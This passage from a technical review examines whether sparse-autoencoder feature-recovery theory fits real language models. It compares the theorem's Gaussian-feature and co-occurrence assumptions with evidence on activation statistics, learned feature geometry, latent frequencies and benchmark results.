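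Excess kurtosis values in the tens of thousands must come from pooling the coordinates of many tokens. In a single vector of 768 coordinates, the excess kurtosis can't exceed about 763, even if one coordinate is enormous and all the others are equal. In a pool of 96 such vectors, one enormous coordinate can produce a value of about 74,000. A few massive activations could therefore account for values this large, which are weak evidence about how coordinates are distributed in ordinary vectors.

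Activations can look roughly Gaussian when each vector is measured separately. *Sliding Networks* (2026) standardised each activation vector of a small model with 768 dimensions on its own and found approximately Gaussian shapes in the residual stream. But in the same model, the values entering the nonlinear step of the first feed-forward block had an excess kurtosis between 29 and 79. *Expected Attention* (2025) also describes the vectors that enter feed-forward blocks as roughly Gaussian with a few heavy-tailed outliers, although this description is based on looking at histograms.

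These observations are only weak evidence for a Gaussian V over the alternatives, because when a vector is a sum of many features, its coordinates look Gaussian for almost any V.

Singh (2026), in *RDQ*, reports that 27 of the 32 layers of LLaMA-3-8B fail the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard check of whether data follow a given distribution, here a Gaussian. This is weak evidence because Singh lists six layers that pass, when 27 failures would leave only five, and because with a large sample the test rejects a Gaussian fit even when the departure from it is negligible.

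Ji and colleagues trace the heavy tails to residual connections, which add each block's output to the running sum. They compared standard models with models in which each block's output replaces the previous vector. In a replacement model, each new coordinate is a weighted sum of d values. If those values are independent with excess kurtosis γ, and the squares of the weights aᵢ sum to one, the result has an excess kurtosis of

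γ · Σaᵢ⁴

With equal weights, the excess kurtosis is γ/d. The nonlinearity in these models turns Gaussian inputs into outputs with an excess kurtosis of about 3.1, and mixing 768 such outputs reduces it to 0.004.

A residual connection keeps the old coordinate and adds the new sum to it. If the old coordinate has variance 1 and the new sum has variance m, the formula that Ji and colleagues derive becomes, for large d,

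γ / (1 + m)²

The kurtosis no longer shrinks by a factor of d. When a block adds little compared with what is already in the residual stream, m is small and the heavy tails remain almost unchanged.

The formula never gives a value larger than γ, so it can't explain where the heavy tails come from or account for the growth that Ji and colleagues observed during training. With m = 0.43, their figure for the nonlinearity's output, each addition would halve the kurtosis, and the 48 additions in a 24-layer model would reduce it to almost zero. The account based on attention and error signals offers a reason for outliers to appear, and this theory explains how they persist.

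The experiment better supports the role of residual connections. The replacement model had an excess kurtosis of only 0.26 at layer 16. It also used a different initialisation and optimiser, KL Shampoo, but a standard model trained with KL Shampoo still developed heavy tails, though more slowly than with AdamW. Among models trained with KL Shampoo, removing residual connections lowered average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 45.2 to 43.5 per cent. Ji and colleagues trained each model with a single seed, so small differences in accuracy may be due to chance.

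### Vector length

The lengths of activation vectors seem to fit the Gaussian prediction better than any other property. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, examined 18 models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters and reports that their activation vectors have similar lengths, concentrating in a thin shell. The Gaussian model predicts such a shell, with lengths varying by about 2 per cent in the running example.

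Guda expects constant lengths within a layer partly because models normalise vectors at every layer. In most current models, however, a block normalises only the copy it reads, and the running sum can keep growing. In Oskin's models, the length grew by a factor of 1.59 between layers 1 and 6 and by 1.74 between layers 8 and 11. Singh reports that the variance in LLaMA-3-8B grows 6,548-fold from the first layer to the last. This growth doesn't conflict with the recovery theory, which deals with one layer at a time, but the normalisation can't be what keeps lengths constant within a layer.

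Nearly constant lengths are also weak evidence for a Gaussian V. Vectors of random signs all have exactly the same length, and vectors that consist mostly of a shared mean μ differ little in length. First tokens with massive activations would lie far outside the shell, so the result must depend on which tokens a researcher includes.

### A test based on Stein's lemma

Oskin's study goes beyond single coordinates and lengths by testing whether the activation vectors behave like Gaussian vectors when a layer of the trained network processes them.

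Let h be the activation vector that enters a layer, written as a column, and let w(h) be the vector that the layer adds to it. The layer is nonlinear, but there are two natural ways to summarise it by a matrix. The first is the least-squares fit, the matrix that best predicts w from h over all tokens:

A = E[w(h) (h − μ)ᵀ] Σ⁻¹

Here E is the average over tokens, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of h. The second summary is the average slope:

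J = E[∂w/∂h]

To compute it, we measure how w responds to tiny changes in h for each token and then average the results.

Stein's lemma states that A and J are equal if h is Gaussian, for any reasonably smooth layer. In one dimension, this follows from a property of the bell curve. Its density p satisfies p′(h) = −(h − μ)p(h)/σ², so integration by parts gives

E[w′(h)] = −∫ w(h) p′(h) dh = E[w(h)(h − μ)] / σ²

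The left-hand side is the average slope and the right-hand side is the least-squares slope.

For non-Gaussian distributions, the average slope and the least-squares slope can differ widely. Suppose w(h) = h³ and h has mean 0 and variance 1. If h is Gaussian, both slopes are 3. If h is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the average slope is still 3, but the least-squares slope is 1. Both distributions have the same mean and variance, so the difference comes only from their shape.

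Oskin computed both matrices for the five successful GPT-2-type models and compared them by cosine similarity, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers. The cosine was 0.44 on real activation vectors and 0.98 on synthetic Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance.

The synthetic vectors are a control with the same large mean and unequal variance as the real activations, so neither property can explain the low cosine. In this control, errors in estimating the matrices lower the cosine by only about 0.02. That leaves the non-Gaussian shape of the real distribution as the explanation. Its effect is large, since at a cosine of 0.44 even the best rescaling of one matrix accounts for only about 19 per cent of the sum of the squared entries of the other.

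The choice of distribution also changes how the layer appears to rotate vectors. Oskin isolated the part of A that represents rotation rather than stretching. Replacing the real activations with Gaussian ones changed the direction of this part by about 65 degrees and reduced its size by 18 per cent.

This is strong evidence that the activations in these models are not Gaussian, but it doesn't show that V is not Gaussian. If V is Gaussian and the coefficients are sparse, the activations are still non-Gaussian along the features' own directions. A layer with random weights might pass the test anyway because it isn't sensitive to those directions, but a trained layer presumably responds to features. We would therefore expect a cosine well below 1 from a useful layer even if every entry of V were an independent normal draw.

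Massive activations may also contribute to the result, since they would make the real distribution non-Gaussian whatever the features look like. Testing V itself would require a different control, with synthetic activations X = HV built from a Gaussian V and sparse coefficients H. But this control would work only if the layer responded to the synthetic features, and there is no reason to expect that from a layer trained on real ones.

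If anything, the test supports the recovery theory's requirement that activations not be exactly Gaussian, since the features would then be impossible to identify. However, its scope is narrow, because the models had only 125 million parameters and Oskin excluded four of the nine training runs for failing to produce usable models.

### What centring, rescaling and whitening remove

Researchers often transform activation vectors before training an SAE, which may remove some departures from the Gaussian model. Centring subtracts the mean from every vector, and rescaling gives every vector the same length. Whitening multiplies each centred vector by Σ^(−1/2), which makes the variance equal in all directions.

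| Departure | Centring | Rescaling | Whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large shared mean | Removes it | Leaves a shared direction | Removes it |
| Unequal variance across directions | No effect | Can change it | Removes it |
| Unequal vector lengths | Can change them | Removes them | Can change them |
| Massive activations at first tokens | Little effect | Shortens the vector but not its dominant coordinate's share | Reduces them, but they remain outliers |
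| Non-Gaussian shape | No effect | Can change it | No effect |

Centring the activations changes their cosine similarities a lot but can change very little else. When Holmström and colleagues subtracted the mean, a measure based on each token's nearest neighbours changed by only 0.003 on average across the 21 models, so the tokens' relative positions had hardly depended on the shared mean.

Rescaling works poorly for a vector with a massive activation. The vector in the earlier example is 17 times as long as usual, so rescaling it to the standard length divides its other 1,535 coordinates by 17. The massive coordinate still accounts for 99.7 per cent of the squared length, and any signal about the text becomes very weak.

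Whitening doesn't remove such outliers either. Suppose one token in 2,048 has a massive activation in the same coordinate. Whitening divides that coordinate by its standard deviation, which these rare tokens largely determine, so they still end up about 45 standard deviations from the other tokens. Leaving out the first tokens of each text is simpler and removes most massive activations. Singh, for example, skipped the first eight tokens of each sequence when collecting activations to calibrate a compression method.

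Whitening cannot make a non-Gaussian distribution Gaussian either. It is an invertible linear transformation, so if the whitened activations were Gaussian, reversing it would give Gaussian activations again, and the originals would have been Gaussian too. The mismatch that Oskin found between the two linear summaries would therefore persist after whitening, although the cosine might change.

Whitening also replaces the feature matrix V with VΣ^(−1/2). Whether this brings the matrix closer to the theorem's assumption depends on why the variance was unequal. If the features were Gaussian draws that favoured some directions, with covariance proportional to Σ, whitening would turn them into the independent draws with equal variance that the theorem requires, up to a common scale.

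If V was already standard Gaussian and the unequal variance came from a few very common features, whitening would make V fit the assumption less well. In the earlier example of a feature present in 10 per cent of tokens, the variance along its direction was 47. Whitening would shrink activations along that direction by a factor of about 7 and leave other directions nearly unchanged. The common feature would keep its direction, while the other features would become closer to perpendicular to it than independent Gaussian vectors are.

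## How learned features are arranged and how often they occur together

The shape of the activation cloud depends on both V and H, so we can't tell from it which of the two departs from the theory. It would be more direct to examine the features themselves, including their directions and how often they are present, but nobody can observe a language model's true features. Researchers study substitutes instead, and each kind has its own bias.

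### What stands in for the true features

Token embeddings are the easiest substitute to get because they are part of the model's weights. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* reports that in almost all models most cosines between them are positive, and that values near −1 seem never to occur. Independent Gaussian vectors would give about equal numbers of positive and negative cosines. The survey also suggests that most embeddings are combinations of more basic directions. Such combinations can have positive cosines even when the basic directions are perpendicular. For example, two embeddings that each combine ten perpendicular features of equal strength, and share three of them, have a cosine of 0.3, which is about the average for BERT-large.

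A probe is a simple model trained to predict a chosen property from activation vectors, and its weights give a direction for that property. Probes need labelled examples, so they cover only the concepts that someone thought to label. Their directions can also reflect other properties that tend to occur with the labelled one.

The directions in an SAE's decoder are closest to what the recovery theory describes, and a single SAE provides thousands of them. Their main weakness is that training can blend correlated features into one latent. In toy experiments, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found this blending when an SAE had too many or too few active latents, and decoder directions overlapped least at the correct number. Nobody knows the correct number for a language model, so a wrong number of active latents may account for some of the overlap in real SAEs.

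*A is for Absorption* (2024) describes a kind of blending that arises from hierarchies. Suppose a model has perpendicular features for "starts with S" and for the word "short". An SAE can activate one fewer latent on "short" by giving the "short" latent a direction that contains both features and leaving the "starts with S" latent off. The paper reproduced this with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. The SAE learned one latent per feature when the features were independent, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only with another.

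If the general feature and the special case are equally strong, the blended direction has a cosine of 0.71 with the general feature. The blended directions for two special cases that absorb the same general feature have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, even though all the underlying features are perpendicular. An SAE can therefore produce a cluster of related latents from a feature matrix that has no clusters.

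### Seed dependence

SAEs trained on the same activations often learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of a feed-forward block in Pythia-160M. The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their random seed. Paulo and Belrose then paired the latents of the two SAEs to maximize the average cosine similarity between partners, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

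In one comparison of SAEs trained from different random seeds, only 42 per cent of latents were shared, and the figure was 30 per cent for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs trained from nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents had clear meanings, so they weren't simply noise. Agreement improved with longer training and was higher for SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, but it fell as the number of latents grew.

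SAEs can disagree even on synthetic data that has true features. When Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of TopK SAEs on data built from random unit vectors, matched directions had an average cosine of 0.61, compared with 0.81 on Pythia-160M. The feature strengths in the synthetic data could be negative, which a TopK SAE can't represent. With an activation function that allows both signs, the averages rose to 0.94 on the synthetic data and 0.87 on Pythia-160M. So poor agreement can come from a mismatch between the SAE and the data, and it doesn't show whether a true V exists.

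Seed dependence limits what we can learn about V from any one SAE. A statistic over thousands of latents may be fairly stable between seeds, but a claim about a few particular latents may not be. Much of the evidence below comes from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The Gemma Scope team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed, so comparing these SAEs can't show how much the results depend on the seed.

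### Overlaps between learned directions

Most pairs of learned directions overlap about as little as random vectors do. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) sampled 1,000 decoder directions at a time from SAEs at two layers of a language model and found an average cosine of 0.0007 at layer 9 and 0.0014 at layer 20. Independent random directions would average even closer to zero over so many pairs, but a component of only 0.03 or 0.04 along one shared direction would explain the difference. By contrast, the activation vectors that Holmström and colleagues studied had average cosines of at least 0.86. These decoder directions therefore contain almost none of the large mean that activation vectors share, presumably because the SAE's offset b₀ absorbs it.

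Related latents overlap much more. *A Universal Vibe?* identified a group of latents that respond to informal language in several languages. Their average pairwise cosine was about 0.065 at layer 9 and 0.152 at layer 20. In the running example, the largest cosine between any two Gaussian features would be only about 0.17. An average of 0.152 would arise if each latent had a component of 0.39 along a common direction. That direction could be a general informality feature that the narrower latents have absorbed, or the model's own features could lie close together.

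*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) compared each decoder direction in several Gemma Scope SAEs with its nearest neighbour. The cosines were substantially higher than for random directions, but few were extremely high. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97. In the one SAE where the paper examined these latents, every such neighbour was dead, meaning that it did not activate on any of more than 250 million tokens. These near-duplicates therefore seem to be left over from training.

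Nelson and colleagues measured an overlap score of 0.183 on Pythia-160M, both for TopK SAEs and for SAEs with signed codes. This score corresponds to a typical cosine of 0.048 between latents that compete to represent the same token, compared with 0.036 for random directions. On synthetic data whose true features came in clusters, the TopK SAE scored 0.120 and the signed-code SAE scored 0.229. Clustered features could therefore explain the score on Pythia-160M, but the two synthetic scores differ too much to show how strong the clustering in Pythia-160M is.

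The largest overlaps are negative. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found that many dense latents, which they define as those active on more than 10 per cent of tokens, come in antipodal pairs, whose directions are nearly opposite. They compared each latent with every other, multiplied the cosine between the two encoder directions by the cosine between the two decoder directions, and took the largest product as the latent's score. Most latents active on more than 30 per cent of tokens scored above 0.9. Near-duplicates would also score highly, but the researchers found none, so both cosines must have been below −0.9. The pattern held in SAEs for both Gemma 2 and GPT-2.

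| Measurement | Learned directions | Independent Gaussian directions |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine between randomly chosen latents | 0.0007 and 0.0014 | 0 |
| Average cosine between latents for informal language | 0.065 and 0.152 | 0 |
| Typical size of the cosine between latents competing on a token in Pythia-160M | 0.048 | 0.036 |
| Cosine between antipodal partners | Beyond −0.9 | No lower than about −0.17 in the running example |

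An antipodal pair probably reflects how SAEs represent signed quantities, even though it looks like a severe violation of incoherence. A latent can't be negative, so an SAE needs two opposite latents for a quantity that varies in both directions. For data along a single line, Dorrell's exact solution shows that the best SAE uses one latent if the quantity is at its minimum on more than half of all tokens, and two opposite latents otherwise. The pairs disappear when the activation function allows both signs. The underlying feature matrix could therefore have a single row where the SAE has two latents.

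### How correlated data shapes directions

Absorption could make an SAE add clusters that the model lacks, but placing related features close together may also be useful to the model itself. In the small networks that Elhage and colleagues studied, interference was harmful, and training worked to minimise it. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that interference can be useful when features are correlated.

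They trained small autoencoders on Wikipedia text, using 10,000 common words as features. Each data point recorded which of the words appeared in a passage of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The experimenters therefore knew the true features, while the correlations came from real text. The network compressed each list of 10,000 zeros and ones into a much shorter vector, with a direction wᵢ for each word, and reconstructed word i as

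f̂ᵢ = ReLU( ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ )

Here fᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if absent, and the sum over all other words is the interference. If words occurred independently, the interference would be noise, and small inner products would give the best reconstruction. But passages that mention Christmas often mention December too. A positive inner product between the two directions lets "December" help reconstruct "Christmas", and a negative bias can prevent false positives when "December" appears alone.

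Weight decay may also favour this arrangement during training, because the arrangement needs smaller weights. With n features in d dimensions, filtering out interference requires each direction to have a length of about 1, so the squared weights add up to about n. If the features are so correlated that the data nearly lie in a d-dimensional subspace, the network can instead project onto that subspace, and the squared weights then add up to only d. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the totals are about 10,000 and 200.

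The results matched this account. At 200 dimensions, the directions formed clusters for categories such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. For some words, reconstruction depended almost entirely on the other words present. The network could barely reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word present, but in 81 per cent of validation passages containing it, the other words improved its reconstruction.

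The twelve months formed a circle. January occurs more often with December and February than with August, so the correlation between two months depends roughly on how far apart they are in the year. When correlations follow a cycle like this, the principal components are waves. The two strongest are usually a sine and a cosine that complete one cycle per year, which places each month 30 degrees from the next. Twelve independent Gaussian vectors could also form a ring when projected onto their top two components, but the chance of them falling in calendar order is about one in 20 million.

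Prieto and colleagues cite Engels and colleagues (2025), who found similar circles of months and weekdays in real language models; Bricken and colleagues (2023), who found clusters of related features; and Park and colleagues (2025), who found that features for the members of a category form the corners of a polytope (a shape such as a triangle or tetrahedron). Older word-embedding methods such as Word2Vec and GloVe also represent relations between words as geometric relations between their vectors. In all of these patterns, a vector's direction depends on its meaning, which would not be the case if the vectors were drawn independently from a Gaussian.

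The word experiment also contradicts the idea that all features come from one distribution. As the number of dimensions grew, the months became nearly perpendicular, while the Roman numerals separated less and kept an ordered pattern. In one model with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words, but recovering another 4,073 required a nonlinear decoder. A word's frequency and its correlations with other words both affected how the network represented it.

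These autoencoders only reconstruct which words are present, while a language model predicts the next token, so the effect may be stronger or weaker in a language model. But in this setting the data clearly shaped the geometry, because Prieto and colleagues chose the data and the network learned the geometry from it.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) tested whether toy models trained from different seeds learn the same cosines between the same pairs of classes. It trained ten models for each of several input correlation patterns. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the average correlation between two models' sets of cosines was 0.17 for uncorrelated inputs, 0.25 for inputs correlated in pairs, and 0.80 under a pattern the paper calls global correlation. Chance largely determines which features overlap when inputs are uncorrelated, as in a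 Gaussian V, but has much less influence when they are strongly correlated.

### Circles, maps and other curved shapes

Some circles appear without any correlation between features. Prieto and colleagues trained one network to add numbers on a clock face, where counting starts again after the last number, and another to judge the relative positions of 1,000 American cities. Each pair of numbers or cities appeared only once, so no pair occurred together more often than another. The numbers still formed a circle, and the cities formed a map.

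They explain this by distinguishing features that record whether something is present from features that record a value. A network that compares cities can represent longitude along one direction and latitude along another. Linear probes trained on some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Accuracy fell from 98 to 93 per cent when the researchers kept only the part of the vectors that encodes the coordinates, and to 22 per cent when they removed only that part.

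This distinction matters for deciding whether the assumption about V or the one about H is wrong. If each of the twelve months has its own feature, a circle of months is structure in V. If the network represents the time of year as a value, V needs only two perpendicular directions, and the circle comes from the strengths in H, which are the sine and cosine of an angle. The plotted points look the same in both cases.

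Values fit the theorem's conditions on H poorly. Strengths in H can't be negative, so a circle needs four rows of V, in two antipodal pairs. If all angles are equally common, each row is active for half of them. Each perpendicular row is also active in half of those cases, far above the theorem's limit of about 0.4 per cent in the running example.

SAEs may not reveal such shapes clearly. An SAE could cover a curved surface, or manifold, with many closely spaced latents, in which case neighbouring latents would have very high cosine similarity. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* tested this on synthetic spheres. When all points were the same distance from the centre, the SAE kept using additional latents. When the distance varied, which the paper describes as more realistic, the SAE used only about two latents per dimension, one for the positive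 and one for the negative direction of each axis. The scarcity of nearly identical directions in Gemma Scope is therefore weak evidence against curved features in Gemma 2.

### How often learned features are active

The closest available evidence on how often features occur is how often SAE latents are active. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* ranked the latents in two Gemma Scope SAEs by frequency and found that frequency fell roughly as a power of rank. Between the 100th and the 10,000th latent, the exponent was −0.74 in the SAE with about 16,000 latents (about a 30-fold drop in frequency) and −0.57 in the one with about 32,000 (about a 14-fold drop). In the synthetic data that Chen and colleagues used to study recovery, all features were equally common.

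The theorem's feature balance condition caps the ratio between the frequencies of the most common and the rarest feature at some power of log n. If the same power laws held for all 65,536 features in the running example, the ratio would be about 3,700 or 560, depending on the power law. Both are below the fourth power of log n, which is about 15,000 at this size. But a power law breaks the condition as n grows, because any fixed positive power of n eventually exceeds any fixed power of log n. The measured slopes are only a rough guide to how often the true features occur, since absorption and blending change how often latents are active.

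The number of active latents per token is again far above s = 3. One Gemma Scope SAE with 262,000 latents averages about 121, although such figures depend on settings that researchers choose.

Dense latents conflict more clearly with the theorem. Sun and colleagues report that 0.4 per cent of the latents in an SAE at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B point mostly into a part of the residual stream that hardly affects which token the model predicts. Three-quarters of these latents are dense, and they make up 40 per cent of all dense latents in the SAE, so about 0.75 per cent of the SAE's latents are dense. At that rate, a dictionary of 16,384 latents would have about 120 dense ones, and an average of at least 12 of them would be active on each token.

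Such frequent latents seem to reflect directions that are in frequent use in the activations themselves, rather than a side effect of SAE training. Sun and colleagues removed the directions of the dense latents from the activation vectors and trained a new SAE on what remained, which learned far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE still learned dense ones. Longer training also didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

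Many of these directions have identifiable roles. Some latents track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text, which is always relevant to predicting what comes next. Others promote words that begin with a particular letter, or help control the model's confidence in its prediction. Some latents in the middle layers seem to stand for different ideas in different texts, such as casino facts in one and healthcare in another. If so, they don't fit the assumption that each row of V has one fixed meaning.

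A single feature this common is enough to violate the low co-occurrence condition, H3. Suppose that every token contains exactly 100 features and that one feature occurs in 10 per cent of tokens. Across all appearances of the other features, this common feature is present 9.9 per cent of the time. At least one other feature must therefore appear with it at least 9.9 per cent of the time, no matter how the features depend on each other, which is about 25 times the limit of 0.4 per cent. The highest target frequency in the practical algorithm of Chen and colleagues is also 10 per cent, so the method used on language models targets features that the theorem excludes.

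### General concepts and their special cases

Rare features can violate H3 too. Every labrador is a dog, so if a model has a feature for each concept, "dog" should accompany nearly all appearances of "labrador". That share is about 256 times the limit in the running example. The rarity of either concept doesn't matter, because H3 limits the share of a feature's own appearances that another feature accompanies. Most nouns belong to some broader category, so a model that represents both levels would violate H3 for many pairs.

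Counting how often two SAE latents are active together can miss hierarchies in the language model's features, because SAE training tends to remove them from the latents, as Dorrell's optimality conditions predict. When an SAE absorbs "dog" into "labrador", the "dog" latent turns off for labradors and the measured co-occurrence falls to zero, even though the language model's own features still occur together. We would therefore expect no violations from a well-trained SAE, so their absence among 14 million pairs of latents in GPT-2 small is weak evidence about H.

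How often features occur together also depends on the text. The SAE that Dorrell tested had a latent for French loan words, which was rarely active on the SAE's English training data. On French Wikipedia, it was active so often that it was on whenever a latent for a grammatical function was. A model's features could therefore satisfy H3 on one collection of texts and violate it on another, even though V is the same.

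Some evidence suggests that features with similar directions have similar patterns of activity. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared the latents of two GPT-2 SAEs, one with 768 latents and the other with 1,536. For pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the cosine explained 87 per cent of the variation in how similarly the two latents were active. However, two SAEs often learn the same feature, and two copies of one feature will be active on the same tokens, so the result is weaker evidence about different features within one model.

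### Whether V or H fits worse

The assumptions about H, which limit how often features occur together, fit real models worse than the assumption that feature directions are Gaussian. Typical pairs of learned directions overlap about as little as Gaussian vectors do, and even the group of informal-language latents has an average cosine similarity of only 0.152. Chen and colleagues can identify features only if they are incoherent, and overlaps of this size may be small enough to meet that condition. Their limit on co-occurrence is far stricter, and ordinary feature hierarchies exceed it by a factor of hundreds.

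H may also cause some of the apparent misfit of V. Absorption can create clusters of decoder directions out of perpendicular features, and SAEs turn one signed quantity into two opposite latents. Even when the model's own features do cluster, as the words did in Prieto and colleagues' experiments, they can do so because they occur together.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduced a benchmark of realistic synthetic data with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. It drew the feature directions from a normalised Gaussian V, then adjusted them slightly to reduce their overlaps. Nearly all of the realism came from H. Base frequencies ranged from 0.05 to 40 per cent, an average of 34 features were active at a time, and 10,880 of the features belonged to hierarchies in which a special case could occur only with its general concept. SAEs trained on this data showed several problems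 also seen in SAEs trained on language models, including good reconstruction by latents that match no true feature closely.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the benchmark's settings rather than measuring them in a language model, and they didn't test whether clustered directions would produce the same problems. But their results show that an almost random V is compatible with much of what researchers see in practice if H has enough structure.

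The theorem also depends on V being independent of H, and correlated data can violate this condition even if the overlaps in V look modest. For example, a latent might point exactly along one feature, while a token lacks that feature but contains seven related ones of the same strength. If each related feature has a cosine of 0.152 with the latent's direction, their combined inner product with the latent is slightly larger than the missing feature's would have been. With seven unrelated Gaussian features in 1,536 dimensions, the overlaps would mostly cancel, and the combined inner product would typically be about 7 per cent as large as the missing feature's.

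## What happens to recovery when features are not Gaussian

Chen and colleagues give two reasons to expect that their training method doesn't need Gaussian features. First, it recovered synthetic features drawn at random from a sphere, although these are almost Gaussian. Second, it performed well on the activations of real language models, which presumably have realistic features. But nobody knows what those features are, so we can't check whether the method recovered them.

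### Features drawn from a sphere

In the synthetic experiment, every token contained three features of equal strength, and each feature was a random point on the unit sphere in d dimensions. Chen and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 latents on 128 features and SAEs with 262,000 latents on 65,536 features. They varied d and the target activation frequency p, and measured the feature recovery rate, the share of features that at least one latent matches closely.

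The results matched the theory, which predicts recovery when p lies between a feature's own frequency f and the smaller of √f and d·f, ignoring powers of log n. With 128 features, f was 2.3 per cent, and recovery was high for a wide range of p above f. The range was widest when the number of dimensions d exceeded 128, because the features no longer had to share dimensions. With 65,536 features in fewer than 256 dimensions, f was 0.0046 per cent, and p had to stay close to f, within a range that narrowed as d fell.

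The experiment is good evidence for the frequency band but very weak evidence about non-Gaussian features. Its feature directions have exactly the distribution that the theorem assumes. Only the lengths differ, and in a Gaussian V the lengths vary by about 11 per cent in 40 dimensions. The experiment still assumes that features are independent of each other and that no direction is more likely than another, which are the two parts of the Gaussian assumption that real models are most likely to violate.

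Chen and colleagues argue that drawing feature vectors from a sphere is more realistic than drawing them from a Gaussian, because language models often apply layer normalisation to their features. But layer normalisation rescales the whole activation vector, which is a sum of many features, so it doesn't give each feature the same length.

Recovery scores under their measure would also be hard to compare between a Gaussian V and a structured one. A latent matches a feature if the angle between them is at most a third of the smallest angle between any two true features. In the running example, the largest cosine between two features is 0.16, so a latent needs a cosine of about 0.89 with a feature to match it. If V contained a single pair of features with a cosine of 0.9, a latent would need a cosine of about 0.99 to match any feature, even one far from that pair.

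The recovery rate also measures only how well an SAE recovers feature directions, and an SAE with the right directions can still produce incorrect codes. The shrinking example of Cui and colleagues includes a third feature, perpendicular to the two opposite ones, with strength 0.5. An SAE with exactly the right weights would have a recovery rate of 100 per cent, but it returns the third feature's strength unchanged while shrinking the other two to 0.2 and 0, so the weakest feature appears to be the strongest.

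### Benchmark results on language models

Chen and colleagues trained SAEs on the outputs of feed-forward blocks at layers 2, 13 and 26 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, with GitHub code or Wikipedia articles as the input text. For a given number of active latents, Group Bias Adaptation (GBA) reconstructed the activations about as well as TopK and better than the L1 method.

They also trained a GBA SAE with 66,000 latents on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared it with six existing SAEs from SAEBench, a public collection of tests for SAEs. The GBA SAE averaged 309 active latents per token, and the others averaged between 305 and 469.

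| Measure | GBA | Best of the other six | Worst of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.902 | 0.871 | 0.816 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.0041 | 0.0158 | 0.1355 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.296 | 0.332 | 0.228 |
| Sparse probing | 0.956 | 0.959 | 0.957 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.184 | 0.312 | 0.026 |
| Share of latents ever active | 0.970 | 0.918 | 0.711 |
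| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.737 | 0.764 | 0.709 |
| RAVEL cause | 0.694 | 0.749 | 0.670 |
| RAVEL isolation | 0.779 | 0.778 | 0.742 |

GBA ranked first on four of the nine measures, although its lead on RAVEL isolation was only 0.001. It ranked last on sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can classify text, but all seven SAEs scored within 0.003 of each other. The RAVEL scores and the two measures of spurious correlations and targeted perturbations test whether changing some latents affects one property of the text without affecting others. GBA ranked in the middle on most of these.

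None of these measures compares latents with true features. The absorption score is the most relevant to the theory, because the hierarchies that cause absorption break the theorem's limit on co-occurrence. Latents that don't represent the general feature at all could also produce a low score, so Chen and colleagues checked how well their latents predicted a word's first letter. The F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected, was between 0.6 and 0.7, compared with less than 0.5 for standard SAEs in earlier work. GBA seems to handle this hierarchy better than other methods, but an F1 score of 0.7 is far from full recovery.

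The results also depend on how many latents are active per token. With 133 instead of 309, GBA's score for removing spurious correlations fell from 0.296 to 0.107, while six comparable SAEs scored between 0.209 and 0.391. The share of latents that were ever active fell to 72 per cent.

### What agreement between seeds says about recovery

Since the true features of a language model are unknown, Chen and colleagues compared SAEs trained from six random seeds. They matched each latent in one SAE to the latent in another with the highest cosine similarity. On average over the 15 pairs of seeds, 0.37 per cent of GBA latents had a match above 0.9, compared with 0.32 per cent for TopK.

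In an SAE with 66,000 latents, these shares correspond to about 240 and 210 latents. The difference of about 30 latents is small but consistent, since the standard deviation between pairs of seeds was about 0.01 percentage points. Among the tenth of GBA latents with the highest maximum activation, 3.66 per cent had a match. These matched latents make up 0.366 per cent of all GBA latents, so nearly all the matches were in this group.

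The L1 method was more consistent than GBA on most selections of latents. GBA was more consistent only among the 30 or so latents with the highest maximum activation. Latents were more likely to have a match if their activation rose sharply on a few tokens and stayed low on the rest. One GBA latent of this kind activated just before the model produced the word "class" in program code, and another activated before the names of operating systems such as Ubuntu, Windows and macOS.

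Nelson and colleagues point out that agreement between runs is necessary for recovering the true features, since two runs that find different features can't both have found all of them. This gives an upper bound on how many features GBA recovered. Two directions that both have a cosine of at least 0.975 with the same feature are within 26 degrees of each other, so their cosine with each other is at least 0.9. Every feature that both SAEs recover this accurately therefore produces a matching latent. Only about 240 latents matched, so both SAEs recovered at most about 240 features this accurately.

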